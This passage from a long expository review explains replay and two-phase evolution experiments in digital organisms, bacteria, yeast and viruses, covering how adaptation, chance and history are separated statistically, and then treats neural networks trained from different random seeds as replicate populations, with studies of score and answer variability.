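That means eight reruns, or nine runs including the original.

The figure of one third is less certain than it seems, because the ten values from each run are not independent. A run with longer programs than another at one time will tend to have longer programs at the next, so one early difference can make two runs look significantly different throughout. Taylor and Hallam recognised that differences could accumulate, so they repeated the test on the changes between successive times, and almost all the significant differences disappeared. They concluded that the runs behaved alike over short periods and that small differences built up. But the average of successive changes depends only on the first and last values, while the ups and downs in between add noise, so the second test could easily miss real differences.

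The formula also assumes that every original run has the same chance of being matched. Suppose instead that 80% of runs end one way and 20% another. Two runs then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, close to Taylor and Hallam's 2/3. The formula would put the chance that eight reruns all match the original at 0.68^8, or about 5%. The actual chance that all nine runs end alike is 0.8^9 + 0.2^9, or about 13%, because the original usually ends the more common way, and each rerun then has an 80% chance of matching it.

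Even when the rule works, it predicts only that some variation will appear. Nine runs are too few to estimate how common each outcome is, and they may miss rare ones. Taylor and Hallam thought their rule should apply broadly to similar systems of self-replicating programs but said it probably revealed little about biological evolution. Their populations were tiny by comparison, and the programs hardly interacted. They also noted that which pairs of runs differed depended on the measure used.

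### Which mutation made learning likely

With programs, researchers can also search a population's history one mutation at a time. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, did this in Avida, another system of self-replicating programs. Their programs had to follow a path on which one number signalled a left turn and another a right turn. Both numbers were random for each newborn program, so it could not inherit them. To follow the path perfectly, a program had to remember the first turn cue it met, which always meant left, and treat the other as right.

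Ferguson and Ofria evolved 200 populations from one ancestor, and 16 ended with this kind of learning. Most of the others relied on guessing and correcting their mistakes. The researchers chose four of the successful populations and traced each one's most common final genotype back to the ancestor. Each step in such a lineage is a change in genotype, usually a single mutation. They ran 50 replays from each 50th step, up to step 1,000. They then restarted evolution from every step in the part of each lineage where the share of successful replays rose most.

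In the first lineage, the share initially fluctuated around 8%, the ancestor's level. It rose to 20% at step 400, 44% at step 450 and 84% at step 500, although learning did not appear until step 537. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) mention the most striking single mutation from the Avida study. It occurred 26 steps before learning appeared and raised the chance of evolving learning by 64 percentage points, but it lowered fitness, so nobody could have identified it from fitness alone.

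The researchers counted a step as potentiating if it raised the share by at least 25 percentage points. With 50 replays per step, even a threshold this large can produce a false alarm. If the true probability stayed at 50%, the measured share would rise by that much between two given steps about 0.6% of the time, and a window of 50 steps would contain at least one such jump about a quarter of the time. Chance could not plausibly explain a jump of 64 points, but a jump of 25 would be worth checking with a new set of replays.

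Three of the four lineages were the shortest of the 16, chosen to save computing time, and the fourth was the shortest that had passed through a stage of error correction. They were therefore not a random sample. All four had evolved learning, so the probability of evolving it was bound to rise at some point in each.

### Choosing and recording a history

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) wrote a guide to replay experiments for people who use artificial evolution to solve problems. They divide a replay experiment into five steps: choosing an outcome and a population, recording the population's history, restarting the population from several points in that history, measuring the outcomes, and analysing how they change with the starting point.

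They recommend choosing a rare outcome. If all 50 populations solve a problem, the starting population was already almost certain to succeed, so later events aren't needed to explain the success. If only one of the 50 does, something in its history probably raised its odds. But the outcome must have occurred at least once. If every replay from every point fails, the results don't show what would have helped.

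Detailed records take up a lot of storage, so the guide suggests first running the populations without them. The researcher can then choose which populations to replay and rerun those with the same seeds, this time saving everything. If the system is perfectly reproducible, the history will be identical. Microbiologists can't recreate a history this way and can restart only from samples they had already frozen.

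A full snapshot contains every organism and anything else that affects its future, such as its position on a grid. When a snapshot is impossible or too large, researchers restart from a sample. In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson (2026) measured how much restarting from a sample affects whether a simulated population reaches the highest peak of a rugged fitness landscape. Each population had 1,000 organisms, and each organism was a string of 20 bits.

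| What each replay starts from | Measured probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| The whole population | The baseline for comparison |
| A random sample of 1%, 5% or 10%, copied to full size | Slightly too low on average, and more variable with smaller samples |
| Copies of the most common genotype at that time | Usually too low |
| Copies of an ancestor of the genotype that was most common at the end | Usually too high |

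The last two errors have the same source. A potentiating mutation begins in a single organism, which may leave no descendants. Researchers remove this risk if they fill the whole population with copies of that organism, but if they copy only the most common genotype, they leave the mutation out until it has become common. The Avida replays started from ancestors of the final genotype, so Escondo and Ferguson think they probably overestimated the chance of evolving learning. Many laboratory replays, including the citrate replays, started from single clones, which may have had the opposite effect.

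### Finding the critical interval

Ferguson and Lalejini recommend the coarse-to-fine search used in Avida. With 100 replays from each of 1,000 generations, a full search would take 100,000 replays. Starting from every 50th generation would take about 2,000, and then replaying every generation in one interval of 50 would take another 5,000. However, the probability can fall as well as rise, and the search will miss a rise that reverses between two of the coarse starting points.

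The researcher also has to decide how long each replay should run. Laboratory replays usually all run for the same length of time, as the citrate replays did with their daily transfers. For computer experiments, Ferguson and Lalejini recommend running every replay to the original end point. If the original run lasted 1,000 generations, a replay from generation 300 would run for another 700.

Replays that run to the original end point can give different results from replays of equal length. Suppose an outcome has a constant 0.1% chance of occurring in each generation, regardless of history. Among replays that run to generation 1,000, it would occur in 63% of those started at the beginning but only 10% of those started at generation 900. If every replay lasted 300 generations, it would occur in 26% from either starting point. So if an outcome becomes less common in later restarts that run to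 the original end point, the reason may be only that less time was left. A rise is more convincing evidence that history matters, because it occurs despite the shorter time. Equal-length replays avoid this bias, but if they are short, early restarts may fail only because the outcome takes longer to evolve.

Even after the search has narrowed the change to one step, that step may include several events. If an organism gained mutations A and B together, the researcher can measure only their combined effect by restarting from its parent and from the organism itself. To separate the effects, the researcher can construct two organisms that never existed, one with only A and one with only B, and restart from each. Ferguson and Lalejini call this an engineered replay, a term that also covers restarts under altered conditions. They advise always running ordinary replays alongside for comparison.

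### When potential and fitness part ways

To demonstrate the method, Ferguson and Lalejini evolved small programs to sort whole numbers into three groups: below 1,000, above 2,000 and in between. Each population had 500 programs and evolved for 200 generations. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training cases it answered correctly. Of 1,000 populations, 529 got stuck at exactly 75%, and only three produced a program that also passed 1,000 new test cases.

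The researchers reran those three histories with the same seeds and saved the whole population at every generation. They then ran 100 replays from each generation until the solution had appeared, and each replay ran to generation 200. The total was roughly 37,000 replays, which was feasible only because the programs were small and the runs short.

In the first population, the best program's fitness rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of eventually finding a solution hardly changed. At generation 39, that chance jumped from 1% to 40% while the best fitness stayed at 75%. By generation 57, essentially every replay succeeded, although the original population took another 18 generations to find its solution. In the second population, fitness and the chance of success rose together, but by very different amounts. At generation 93, the best fitness increased from 75% to 76%, while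 the chance of success went from 5% to 62%.

The third population passed 75% fitness without becoming more likely to succeed, and at times its chances fell substantially. It reached 99% fitness and stayed there until around generation 170, when one event made the solution likely and also produced it. A program can therefore answer 99% of the cases correctly and still be unlikely to evolve into a complete solution.

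Three populations are too few to say how often potential and fitness diverge. The researchers did not run engineered replays to isolate the causes, but they checked which mutations had occurred along the main lineage at each population's largest jump. The second and third populations had each gained two mutations, either of which might have been responsible. In the first, the chance of success rose from 1% to 40% with no genetic change in the main lineage, so the cause may have been a change in the rest of the population, such as a promising genotype becoming common enough to survive.

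## Separating adaptation, chance and history in two-phase experiments

Historical difference experiments usually have two phases. Lineages first evolve apart, then evolve in the same new environment. If their pasts no longer matter, populations from different founders should end up differing no more than replicates of a single founder. Travisano, Mongold, Bennett and Lenski made this comparison quantitative in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), and many later experiments have used their method.

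### From glucose to maltose

Travisano and colleagues took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, when the populations varied widely in fitness on maltose. They used each clone to start three new populations. These 36 populations evolved for 1,000 generations in a medium with maltose in place of glucose.

Fitness on maltose converged. Clones that started with much lower fitness gained the most, so by the end it made little difference which clone a population came from. *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (Bundy, 2021) describes the earlier differences as largely erased, while *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2022) stresses that they shrank without disappearing. Cell size depended more on a population's history. Selection acts directly on fitness, but cells of many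 sizes can grow well on maltose, so selection did less to make the populations similar in cell size.

### How the partition works

The method divides the result into adaptation, chance and history. Suppose each founder gives rise to n populations, and let Yᵢⱼ be the final fitness of population j from founder i:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + Hᵢ + Cᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all founders. Hᵢ is how far the descendants of founder i tend to lie from μ, and Cᵢⱼ is how far one population lies from what is typical for descendants of its founder. Adaptation is the change in μ between the start and end of the second phase. History is the variance of H, σ²(H), and chance is the variance of C, σ²(C).

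The variance due to chance is the easier one to estimate. Replicates of one founder begin with the same genotype in the same environment, so any real differences between them arose by chance during the second phase. The within-founder mean square, which is the variance among replicates averaged over all founders, estimates σ²(C).

The variance among founder averages overstates history, because each average covers only n populations. Even if all the founders were equivalent, their averages would differ a little by luck. The expected variance among them is σ²(H) + σ²(C)/n. The between-founder mean square is n times the observed variance among the averages, so its expected value is nσ²(H) + σ²(C). Subtracting the within-founder mean square and dividing by n leaves history:

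σ²(H) = (MS between founders − MS within founders) / n

Statisticians call this a nested analysis of variance, because each population descends from only one founder. The same calculation would work for networks fine-tuned several times from each of several pretraining runs.

Suppose each founder has three replicates, the between-founder mean square is 0.040, and the within-founder mean square is 0.010. The variance due to chance is the within-founder mean square, 0.010. The variance due to history is (0.040 − 0.010)/3, which is also 0.010, even though the between-founder mean square is four times the within-founder one. To compare history and chance with adaptation, researchers take square roots, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. If average fitness rose from 1.0 to 1.3, adaptation was 0.3, three times the standard deviation due to either history or chance.

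With twelve founders, a ratio of at least four between the mean squares would occur only about 0.2% of the time if history had no effect. The size of the effect is much less certain. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, the 95% confidence interval for the history variance runs from about a fifth to about four times the chance variance. The variance estimate can be negative when founder averages happen to differ less than chance alone would predict, and researchers usually treat a negative estimate as zero.

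If a researcher measures each population only once, measurement error adds to the chance component. Repeated assays add a third level to the analysis, which lets the researcher subtract this error too. Independent errors do not bias the history estimate, because they raise both mean squares by the same amount. But if a researcher assays all the descendants of one founder on the same day, any effect of that day will look like history.

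### Final fitness and fitness gained

To tell whether selection has erased history, we need to compare the variance among founders at the end with their variance at the start. Suppose three founders begin with fitnesses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and consider two possible results:

| | Final fitness | Gain in fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection erases history | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| History persists in full | 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |

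Adaptation is 0.3 in both cases. In the first case, the history variance is zero for final fitness and 0.04 for the gain in fitness. In the second, these values are reversed. A claim about the importance of history therefore has to specify whether it concerns final fitness or the gain.

In a plot of gain against starting fitness, a slope of −1 means that the founders' initial differences have vanished, and a slope of zero means that they remain. Measurement error pushes the slope downward and exaggerates convergence, because when a researcher overestimates a founder's starting fitness and subtracts that estimate from the final fitness, the gain looks too small.

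### When starting fitness predicts the gain

If less fit founders reliably gain more, a researcher may be able to predict the gains without knowing the founders' genotypes. *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 640 yeast populations, ten from each of 64 closely related founders, over 500 generations. Less fit founders generally adapted faster. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues, 2023) reports that history explained about half of the variance in fitness in the yeast experiment, mostly because less fit founders gained more.

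However, when Kryazhimskiy and colleagues sequenced 104 evolved clones, they found no sign that the founder's genotype constrained which mutations came next. They also reconstructed combinations of mutations and found the pattern of diminishing returns described earlier. They concluded that beneficial mutations interact strongly, but only through their combined effect on fitness. Two strains with very different mutations but equal fitness should then adapt at about the same rate.

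Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tracked more than 18,000 populations of yeast strains that each lacked a single gene but were otherwise nearly identical. Jerison, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast*, instead used 230 offspring of a cross between two diverged strains. They found that the starting genotype strongly affected adaptability and could also change the genetic basis of later evolution.

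Smith and colleagues varied both distant ("deep") and recent ("shallow") history in one experiment. They varied deep history by choosing four natural strains of *E. coli*, the least similar two of which shared only 57% of their combined genes. They varied shallow history by using four versions of each strain, one unmodified and three with a different added mutation each, which gave 16 founders. The added mutations had been beneficial in an earlier experiment on glucose. Three replicates of each founder evolved in each of four media for 2,000 generations, for a total of 192 populations.

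Deep history had a large effect on final fitness. In two of the media, based on amino acids and the protein trypsin, it contributed more than adaptation. Much of this effect was already present at the start, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the change in fitness as the outcome. Deep history then mattered less and shallow history mattered more, and the two contributed about equally on glucose and amino acids. Chance was generally small and not statistically significant in either analysis.

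Starting fitness predicted the gains only among close relatives. Within a natural strain, fitter versions gained less in 15 of 16 comparisons. Across all 16 founders, the correlation between starting fitness and gain was weakly positive in three media and negative in one, and only the negative correlation was significant at the 5% level. Relatedness was no better a predictor. Related strains changed alike in only three of the 48 tested combinations of medium, added mutation and measure of relatedness, about as many as a 5% test would produce by chance.

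Chance may have had only a small role because the experiment was short. Smith and colleagues suggest that early mutations affected similar pathways in all the replicates, and expect chance to matter more relative to shallow history in a longer experiment. A single added mutation is a substantial difference when populations start to evolve, but matters much less once every replicate has acquired several mutations of its own.

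### Different pasts in the same medium

Founders can also differ because they adapted to different conditions. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) used 16 *E. coli* populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations, four in each of four environments. The environments differed in food (acetate, glycerol, gluconate or glucose), container and oxygen supply. From each population they started two new ones, one from a single clone and one from a sample of the whole population, and evolved them all for another 1,000 generations on glycerol in shaken plates. Contamination in two of the lines left 14 histories to compare.

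Fitness and growth rate both improved, but how much they improved depended on the earlier environment. Populations from acetate gained the most fitness. Starting fitness does not fully explain these differences, because populations from acetate, glycerol and gluconate began the second phase at similar fitness levels and ended it at very different ones.

To see which populations had converged, the researchers calculated the change in the gap between each pair:

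change in gap = |difference at the end| − |difference at the start|

A negative value means convergence. For example, if two populations start with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2 and end at 1.40 and 1.45, the result is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. Populations from acetate diverged in fitness from those from gluconate and glucose. Populations from acetate and glucose converged in growth rate with those from glycerol. The researchers did not run a significance test on the 91 pairs, because each population appears in many of them.

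The experiment could isolate the effect of the earlier environment, because several populations had evolved in each one, but not the effect of each population's own history. Each clone founded only one new population, so differences between populations from the same environment could have arisen in either phase. Separating the contributions of the two phases would have required several replicates per clone, as in the maltose experiment.

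In the first phase, the genes that mutated repeatedly differed between environments. In the second, Plucain and colleagues found 31 new mutations, and which genes mutated repeatedly did not clearly depend on where a population had evolved before. Ten of the 14 clones ended with mutations in genes for using glycerol, and three clones with three different histories had mutations in *flu*, a gene that affects how cells clump together. With so few mutations, however, the test could detect only a strong effect of history. The sequencing may also have missed larger rearrangements, and different mutations in the same gene can have different effects.

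*Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena, 2013) reports almost the opposite result for the 60 lines of plant virus described in Blount and colleagues' review. Ten lines from each of six host histories went through 15 transfers on tobacco. Before these transfers, lines often infected their own earlier hosts better, or harmed them more, than other lines did, but this advantage largely disappeared. How well a line infected a plant or how much it harmed it before the transfers generally did not predict how it did afterwards, with one exception among the four host species.

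The effects of history persisted much more in their genomes. Of the 94 mutations present after the first phase, 68 were still there after the second. The average genetic distance between groups with different histories also rose by 91%, but the distance between lines with the same history rose by 90%, so most of the new divergence would have occurred even without different histories.

Past adaptation can matter in medicine too, because a bacterium that meets a new antibiotic has often already evolved resistance to another. Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, studied *Acinetobacter baumannii* that had adapted to ciprofloxacin either in biofilms, where cells grow attached to a surface, or in well-mixed cultures. The biofilm populations had evolved less resistance to ciprofloxacin and become more sensitive to β-lactams, the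 drug family that includes penicillin. The researchers then exposed the bacteria to rising concentrations of new β-lactams. Stronger selection reduced the effect of history but did not eliminate it. Populations with a biofilm past evolved more limited resistance and often lost their ciprofloxacin resistance by reversing earlier mutations.

Such a reversal could be useful for treatment, since the old drug might work again. But *History shapes regulatory and evolutionary responses to tigecycline* warns that the routes to resistance may depend heavily on a strain's history, which would limit how widely doctors could use such a strategy.

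### Two routes to heat tolerance, followed by cold

From the 115 heat-adapted *E. coli* populations described earlier, Batarseh and colleagues chose ten founding clones whose different histories had left known mutations. Five had a mutation in *rpoB* and five had one in *rho*. They then evolved six populations from each clone, plus twelve from the original ancestor, for 1,000 generations at 19°C, near the lowest temperature at which *E. coli* can grow.

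Populations on the *rho* route ended 6.4% fitter than the original ancestor at 19°C, compared with 1.0% for those on the *rpoB* route. The average gap between the routes was 3.6 percentage points at the start and 5.4 at the end, so selection had not erased it. The route explained 10% of the variance in final fitness, and the founder within a route explained another 23%. The founder effect was significant only in a rank-based test, which is more trustworthy here because fitness was not normally distributed.

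These percentages appear to be shares of the total sum of squares, which differ from the variance components in the maltose experiment. In the worked example above, the between-founder sum of squares is 11 × 0.040 = 0.44 and the within-founder sum is 24 × 0.010 = 0.24. Founders would account for 65% of the total, even though history and chance have equal variances. This happens because the founder averages include some chance variation.

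The two routes also differed in the slope of fitness gain against starting fitness, which was −1.32 for *rpoB* and +1.01 for *rho*. Final fitness is starting fitness plus the gain, so adding one to each slope gives the slope of final fitness against starting fitness. The less fit *rpoB* founders therefore tended to finish slightly ahead, while the initial differences among *rho* founders roughly doubled, though the *rho* slope for gain was not significantly different from zero. If starting fitness alone determined the gain, the two slopes for gain should have matched. But each is based on only five founders, and one very unfit *rpoB* founder may have produced much of the contrast.

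Genetic changes also depended on history. Of the mutations that arose in the cold, 119 had taken over or nearly taken over a population. For these mutations, populations on the same route shared 18% of their mutated genes on average, compared with 6% for populations on different routes. When every mutation above a frequency of 5% was included, the figures were nearly equal, at 39% and 37%. This would be expected if history affects which mutations succeed more than which ones occur. Shared founders may explain some of the similarity within a route, and the comparison did not separate out this effect.

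### Deeper histories in digital organisms

Travisano and colleagues suspected that a long enough evolutionary history might leave differences too large for later selection to erase. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski tested this in Avida. Ten populations of programs evolved for 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), or about 66,000 generations. During this phase, programs could gain resources by performing any of 38 logic functions.

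The researchers saved the most common genotype in each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. They used these 30 programs as founders, with ten replicates of each in each of two new environments. One environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones. The 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates.

When the second environment still rewarded the old functions, the effect of adaptation was several times as large as that of history for founders with the shortest first phase. With longer first phases, the effect of history grew and that of adaptation shrank, until history's effect was at least as large. Founders with a longer first phase could already do much of what the second environment rewarded, so they had less to gain, and their existing differences continued to affect fitness.

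In the environment where only the new functions counted toward fitness, the founders lost most of their fitness when they were moved. Adaptation there was about the same however long the populations had evolved beforehand. The effect of history still increased with the length of that past, but the effect of adaptation exceeded it within a few thousand updates, even for the longest past. For all ten original populations, a long past reduced adaptation more in the environment that kept the old functions. This result would have a probability of about 0.2% if the environment made no difference.

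Genome length, which selection hardly affected, behaved more like cell size in the maltose experiment. Differences between founders persisted almost unchanged, and they were larger when the founders had longer histories. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami had also found that history mattered more, and adaptation less, when the old and new environments were alike.

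### When the past persists

The experiments used different organisms and outcomes, so their numbers do not form a single scale. The main findings are easier to compare side by side:

| Experiment | Founders and replicates | History in fitness or related traits | History in genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travisano and colleagues | 12 founders, 3 populations each | Mostly erased | Not measured |
| Bedhomme and colleagues | 60 lines, not replicated further | Mostly erased | Most old mutations remained |
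| Kryazhimskiy and colleagues | 64 founders, 10 populations each | Less fit founders adapted faster | No constraint found on new mutations |
| Plucain and colleagues | 14 histories, 2 populations each | Persisted | No effect found on new mutations |
| Smith and colleagues | 16 founders, 3 populations each in 4 media | Persisted, especially between distant strains | Not measured |
| Batarseh and colleagues | 10 founders, 6 populations each | Persisted | Successful new mutations differed by route |
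| Bundy | 30 founders, 10 populations each in 2 environments | Increased with the length of the past | Genome length kept its differences |

Selection erases the effects of history most easily in a trait it acts on directly, when the founders are close relatives and the new environment makes their old advantages irrelevant. These conditions are not sufficient. In the glycerol experiment, the populations shared a recent ancestor and the researchers measured fitness itself, yet history still affected fitness after 1,000 generations. Plucain and colleagues think fitness might converge with more time, so a finding that history's effects persisted may mean only that the second phase ended too soon.

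The genetic results seem to conflict partly because the studies tested different claims. One is that a genome retains its old mutations, which can happen simply because nothing removes them. A stronger claim is that those old mutations influence which new ones succeed. The virus experiment provides good evidence of retention, while the yeast and glycerol experiments tested for an influence on new mutations and did not detect one. The cold experiment did detect one, but it had more populations than the glycerol experiment, and the researchers had deliberately chosen founders from two routes whose mutations seemed to interact differently. Its result therefore shows that old mutations can influence which new ones succeed, but doesn't establish that they usually do.

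### What the three components leave out

The history component measures differences between founders' average outcomes, so it may not capture differences in how predictable those outcomes are. Suppose all the descendants of one founder reach a fitness close to 1.2, while those of another range from 1.0 to 1.4 with the same average. The history variance is zero, although the first founder's outcomes are more predictable. The chance component may not show this difference either, because it averages the variances within founders. A chance variance of 0.010 could mean that every founder has that variance, or that half have 0.001 and the rest have 0.019.

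Averages also mislead when outcomes have two peaks. If half of a founder's descendants reach 1.0 and the other half reach 1.4, no population is near the average of 1.2. A rare innovation such as growth on citrate is especially easy to miss. Suppose one founder has a 10% chance of evolving a trait that adds 0.5 to fitness, and another has no chance at all. Their expected averages differ by only 0.05, and with three replicates per founder, there is a 73% chance that the trait never appears in the first founder's populations.

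The history variance can stay constant even when the fitness ranking of the lineages changes. If founders with fitnesses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 give rise to populations at 1.5, 1.1 and 1.3, respectively, the variance among the three lineages is 0.04 both before and after, but the least fit founder now has the fittest descendants. Plotting the final values against the starting values would reveal this reordering.

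Populations that die out or can't enter the second phase cause another problem, because they have no final fitness to analyse. In the cold experiment, 6 of the 30 populations on the *rpoB* route went extinct, and none of the 30 on the *rho* route did. All six came from the two founders that were least fit at 19°C. The virus experiment originally included a seventh group, which had evolved on pepper plants. Of its nine surviving lines, five could no longer infect tobacco and two caused only local damage, so Bedhomme and colleagues left the whole group out of the second phase. In a separate trial, the lines that caused only local damage still had not recovered after 15 transfers. The conclusion that virus traits converged therefore applies only to histories after which the virus could still spread through tobacco.

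## Networks trained from different random seeds as replicate populations

Networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds are much like replicate populations descended from one founder, so a multi-seed study is a parallel replay experiment. As with Lenski's twelve populations, how repeatable the outcome looks depends on what we compare. The same set of runs can look more or less repeatable depending on whether we compare overall scores, individual answers, behaviour on unfamiliar data or internal mechanisms.

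### What a seed controls

A seed controls the initial weights and the order of the data. It often also controls dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and random changes to the training examples, such as mirroring an image.

Runs with the same seed can still differ, as Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) showed in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. They trained an image classifier 16 times with every seed fixed and identical hardware and software. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, the largest gap they found for any single class with fixed seeds.

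The remaining variation came from how computers carry out the calculations. Programs often prepare data in several parallel processes, and the examples arrive in whatever order the processes finish. Software libraries may time several methods for the same calculation and keep the fastest, which can differ from run to run. The order of additions affects rounding, and tiny differences can grow over many training steps.

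A researcher can remove the variation between runs with the same seed by forcing every calculation to run in a fixed order, but that can make training far too slow. Measuring the variation is easier. The researcher trains several times from the same seed and compares the spread in results with the spread between seeds. In 2020, only about a fifth of the 225 papers in Pham and colleagues' sample that trained and tested networks used several identical runs.

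### Similar scores, with exceptions

Language models are networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a public suite of language models made for studying how training proceeds. Pythia had one run per size, and *PolyPythias* added nine more at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for ten seeds per size and 50 runs in all. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints. Earlier suites covered fewer sizes. MultiBERTs, for example, has 25 runs of a single size.

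In PolyPythias, one seed sets both the initial weights and the batches of data. The program also shuffles the documents before cutting them into training sequences, so a new seed changes the content of the sequences as well as their order. The suite therefore measures the combined effect of the initial weights and the data, and can't separate the two. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), Dodge and colleagues separated them for fine-tuning in 2020 and concluded that they contribute equally.

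Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds for networks of the same size. To find exceptions, van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracy of the ten seeds on each of four tests and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average. They flagged only two of the 50 runs, both of the largest size, and in both the loss had suddenly spiked during training. But two outliers placed at random among the 50 runs would share a size about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that larger networks train less reliably.

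The two-standard-deviation rule works best for detecting a single odd run. If two of ten runs fail equally badly on a test, each lies at most two standard deviations below the average, and the rule flags neither. If five of the ten fail, they lie only about one standard deviation below it, so a skill that half of the runs never acquire would look like ordinary variation.

The weights of the two outliers began to behave differently well before their scores fell. The researchers summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics and used a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence into a few recurring states, to divide training into stages. The eight normal runs passed through the stages in order, while the outliers entered one of the stages too early and later returned to a previous one. However, the method was not a useful early warning because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000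 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably.

Differences in test scores also include sampling error, because some networks do better by luck on a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this error from real differences between runs for BERT, a language model often adapted to new tasks by further training, or fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned each of two versions of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. With an unlimited test set, the estimated figures would be 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between runs thus account for only about 7% of the variance in the smaller version but about 86% in the larger. Measurement error in a fitness assay likewise adds to the apparent effect of chance.

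Large models can also vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs that fine-tuned a language model with 35 billion weights, each with a different seed. Two runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%, a difference larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. They suspect an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with any failure rate from about 1% to 91%. All three runs had a perfect score for reasoning in Greek, but the share of replies that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

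### Different answers from equally accurate networks

Two networks with the same accuracy may get different questions right. If each answers 60% of the questions correctly, they could give the same answer to every question or to as few as 20% of them. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

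Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. On questions with four equally popular answers, two networks would agree 25% of the time by chance. They would agree on 77.5% of the questions at a kappa of 0.7, and on 62.5% at a kappa of 0.5.

The researchers compared every other seed's answers with those of seed 0. On two science tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end. Accuracy improved over much of the same period. The researchers suspect that agreement was high early on because all the networks first settled on the same wrong default answers. Because seed 0 appears in every pair, an unusual seed 0 would lower agreement throughout. Comparing all 45 pairs at each size would show whether seed 0 is unusual.

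Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that networks assign to every possible next token. They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and measured the difference between two runs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the runs give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the divergence is

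KL = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s)/q(s))

where the sum covers all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one run gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero when the probabilities are identical.

Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, the differences between runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Difference between runs | What the networks predict |
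|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Each token about as often as it occurs in the language |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Predictions begin to depend on the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger networks | Predictions make fuller use of the preceding text |

The networks kept getting better at predicting text throughout, even as they became less alike in the third phase. This is possible because a network that ignores the preceding text can do little except match the overall frequency of each token, so all runs arrive at nearly the same predictions. Once the networks start to use the preceding text, different networks can improve in different places first.

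In the last phase, larger networks became similar again faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Agreement also varied widely between words, which the averages don't show. Runs came to agree well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they had started.

Fehlauer and colleagues' five seeds include one of the two outliers among the largest networks. That outlier is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size, which may have made the largest networks look less alike than they normally are. The last phase began at about the time the networks became better at using long stretches of earlier text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the mechanism behind this ability stabilises training, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. The step size was still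 increasing during the early phases, which may have affected when those phases began and ended.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar data

Runs can agree closely on a test that resembles their training data and diverge on one that does not. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes the classic example, in which BERT was fine-tuned 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on sentences like those in training, but from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs in which the subject and object change places. In one such pair, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

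A network could do well in training by treating two sentences with the same words as equivalent in meaning. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that one group of the 100 networks relied on roughly this shortcut, while another made some use of grammar. It also cites a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape. Within a basin, one can move between two networks' weights without a large rise in loss. In evolutionary terms, the two groups reached different fitness peaks of about equal height, and the difference showed only in a new environment. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained BERT, so this divergence did not require different pretraining.

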